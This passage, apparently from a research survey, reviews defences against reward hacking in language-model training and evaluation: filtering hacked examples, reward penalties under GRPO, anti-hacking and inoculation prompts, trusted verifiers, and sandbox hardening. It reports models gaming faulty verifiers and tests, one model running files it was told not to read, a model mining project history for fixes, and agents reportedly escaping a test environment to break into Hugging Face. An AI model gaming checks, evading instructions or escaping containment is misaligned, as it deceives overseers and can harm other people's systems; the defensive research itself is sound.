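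Filtering the fine-tuning data worked best in Countdown-Code. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hacked example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the highest share of any condition. This result also confirms that the hacking came from the hacked examples rather than from fine-tuning in general. The developer has to check each example against the true answer only once. Filtering cannot help when a model discovers a trick during reinforcement learning, as two of the eight models did.

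They also tried penalizing hacks on the same model, starting from the unfiltered data, by giving a hacked pass a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. All three penalties kept hacking below 20% while accuracy continued to improve. The rate of hacks on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. Every hack in Countdown-Code changes a file, so comparing files detects it, but this method can't detect programs that only fit the visible tests.

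A penalty of this kind works only when another rollout in the group solves the task honestly. Suppose a hack earns 0.25 and the other seven rollouts in its group earn 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the hack's advantage is +2.65, the same as without the penalty. If one of the other rollouts is correct, that rollout gets +2.56 and the hack only +0.28. On tasks that the policy never solves, a detected hack would have to earn no more than an honest failure to avoid being reinforced.

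Instructions against hacking were less successful as a training method. They reduced hacking quickly, but the share of problems solved fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer instead instructs the policy to use the loophole during training, then removes that instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated hacking in later use, but the policy's real accuracy fell early in training and only partly recovered.

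Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier at one step in every ten turned most plateaus into delays. This only slightly slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the perfect verifier at every second step prevented the collapse.

The policy usually kept the trick that fooled the faulty verifier and combined it with correct work. The faulty verifier then passed every rollout, so the policy learned only from the training steps that used the trusted verifier. For code, the trusted verifier could be a larger, slower test suite, but the experiment covered only arithmetic.

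### Defences tested on finished models

Warnings are easy to add, and the planted-folder results show that specific warnings work much better than general ones. Even specific warnings can leave loopholes, though. When Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents, it ran the files instead.

Hardening the environment does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction, and many environments need it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) prompted three models to find shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the checkers' code. They found at least one shortcut in 409 tasks (22%). As with Rajan's audit, this is the share of tasks with a known hole, not the rate at which ordinary agents cheat.

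Blocking access to existing answers can change scores considerably. Gui cites a report by Cursor, a coding-tools company, saying that most of one leading model's successes came from recovering the existing fix. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project's later history and the web. Isolating the test environment also protects other people's systems. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

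In Gui's sealed environment, the models still searched but found nothing. Training in such an environment would stop rewarding the searches but might not remove them, because a rollout that searches in vain and then writes a correct patch still earns a full pass. Gui did not train any models, so did not test whether the searching would fade.
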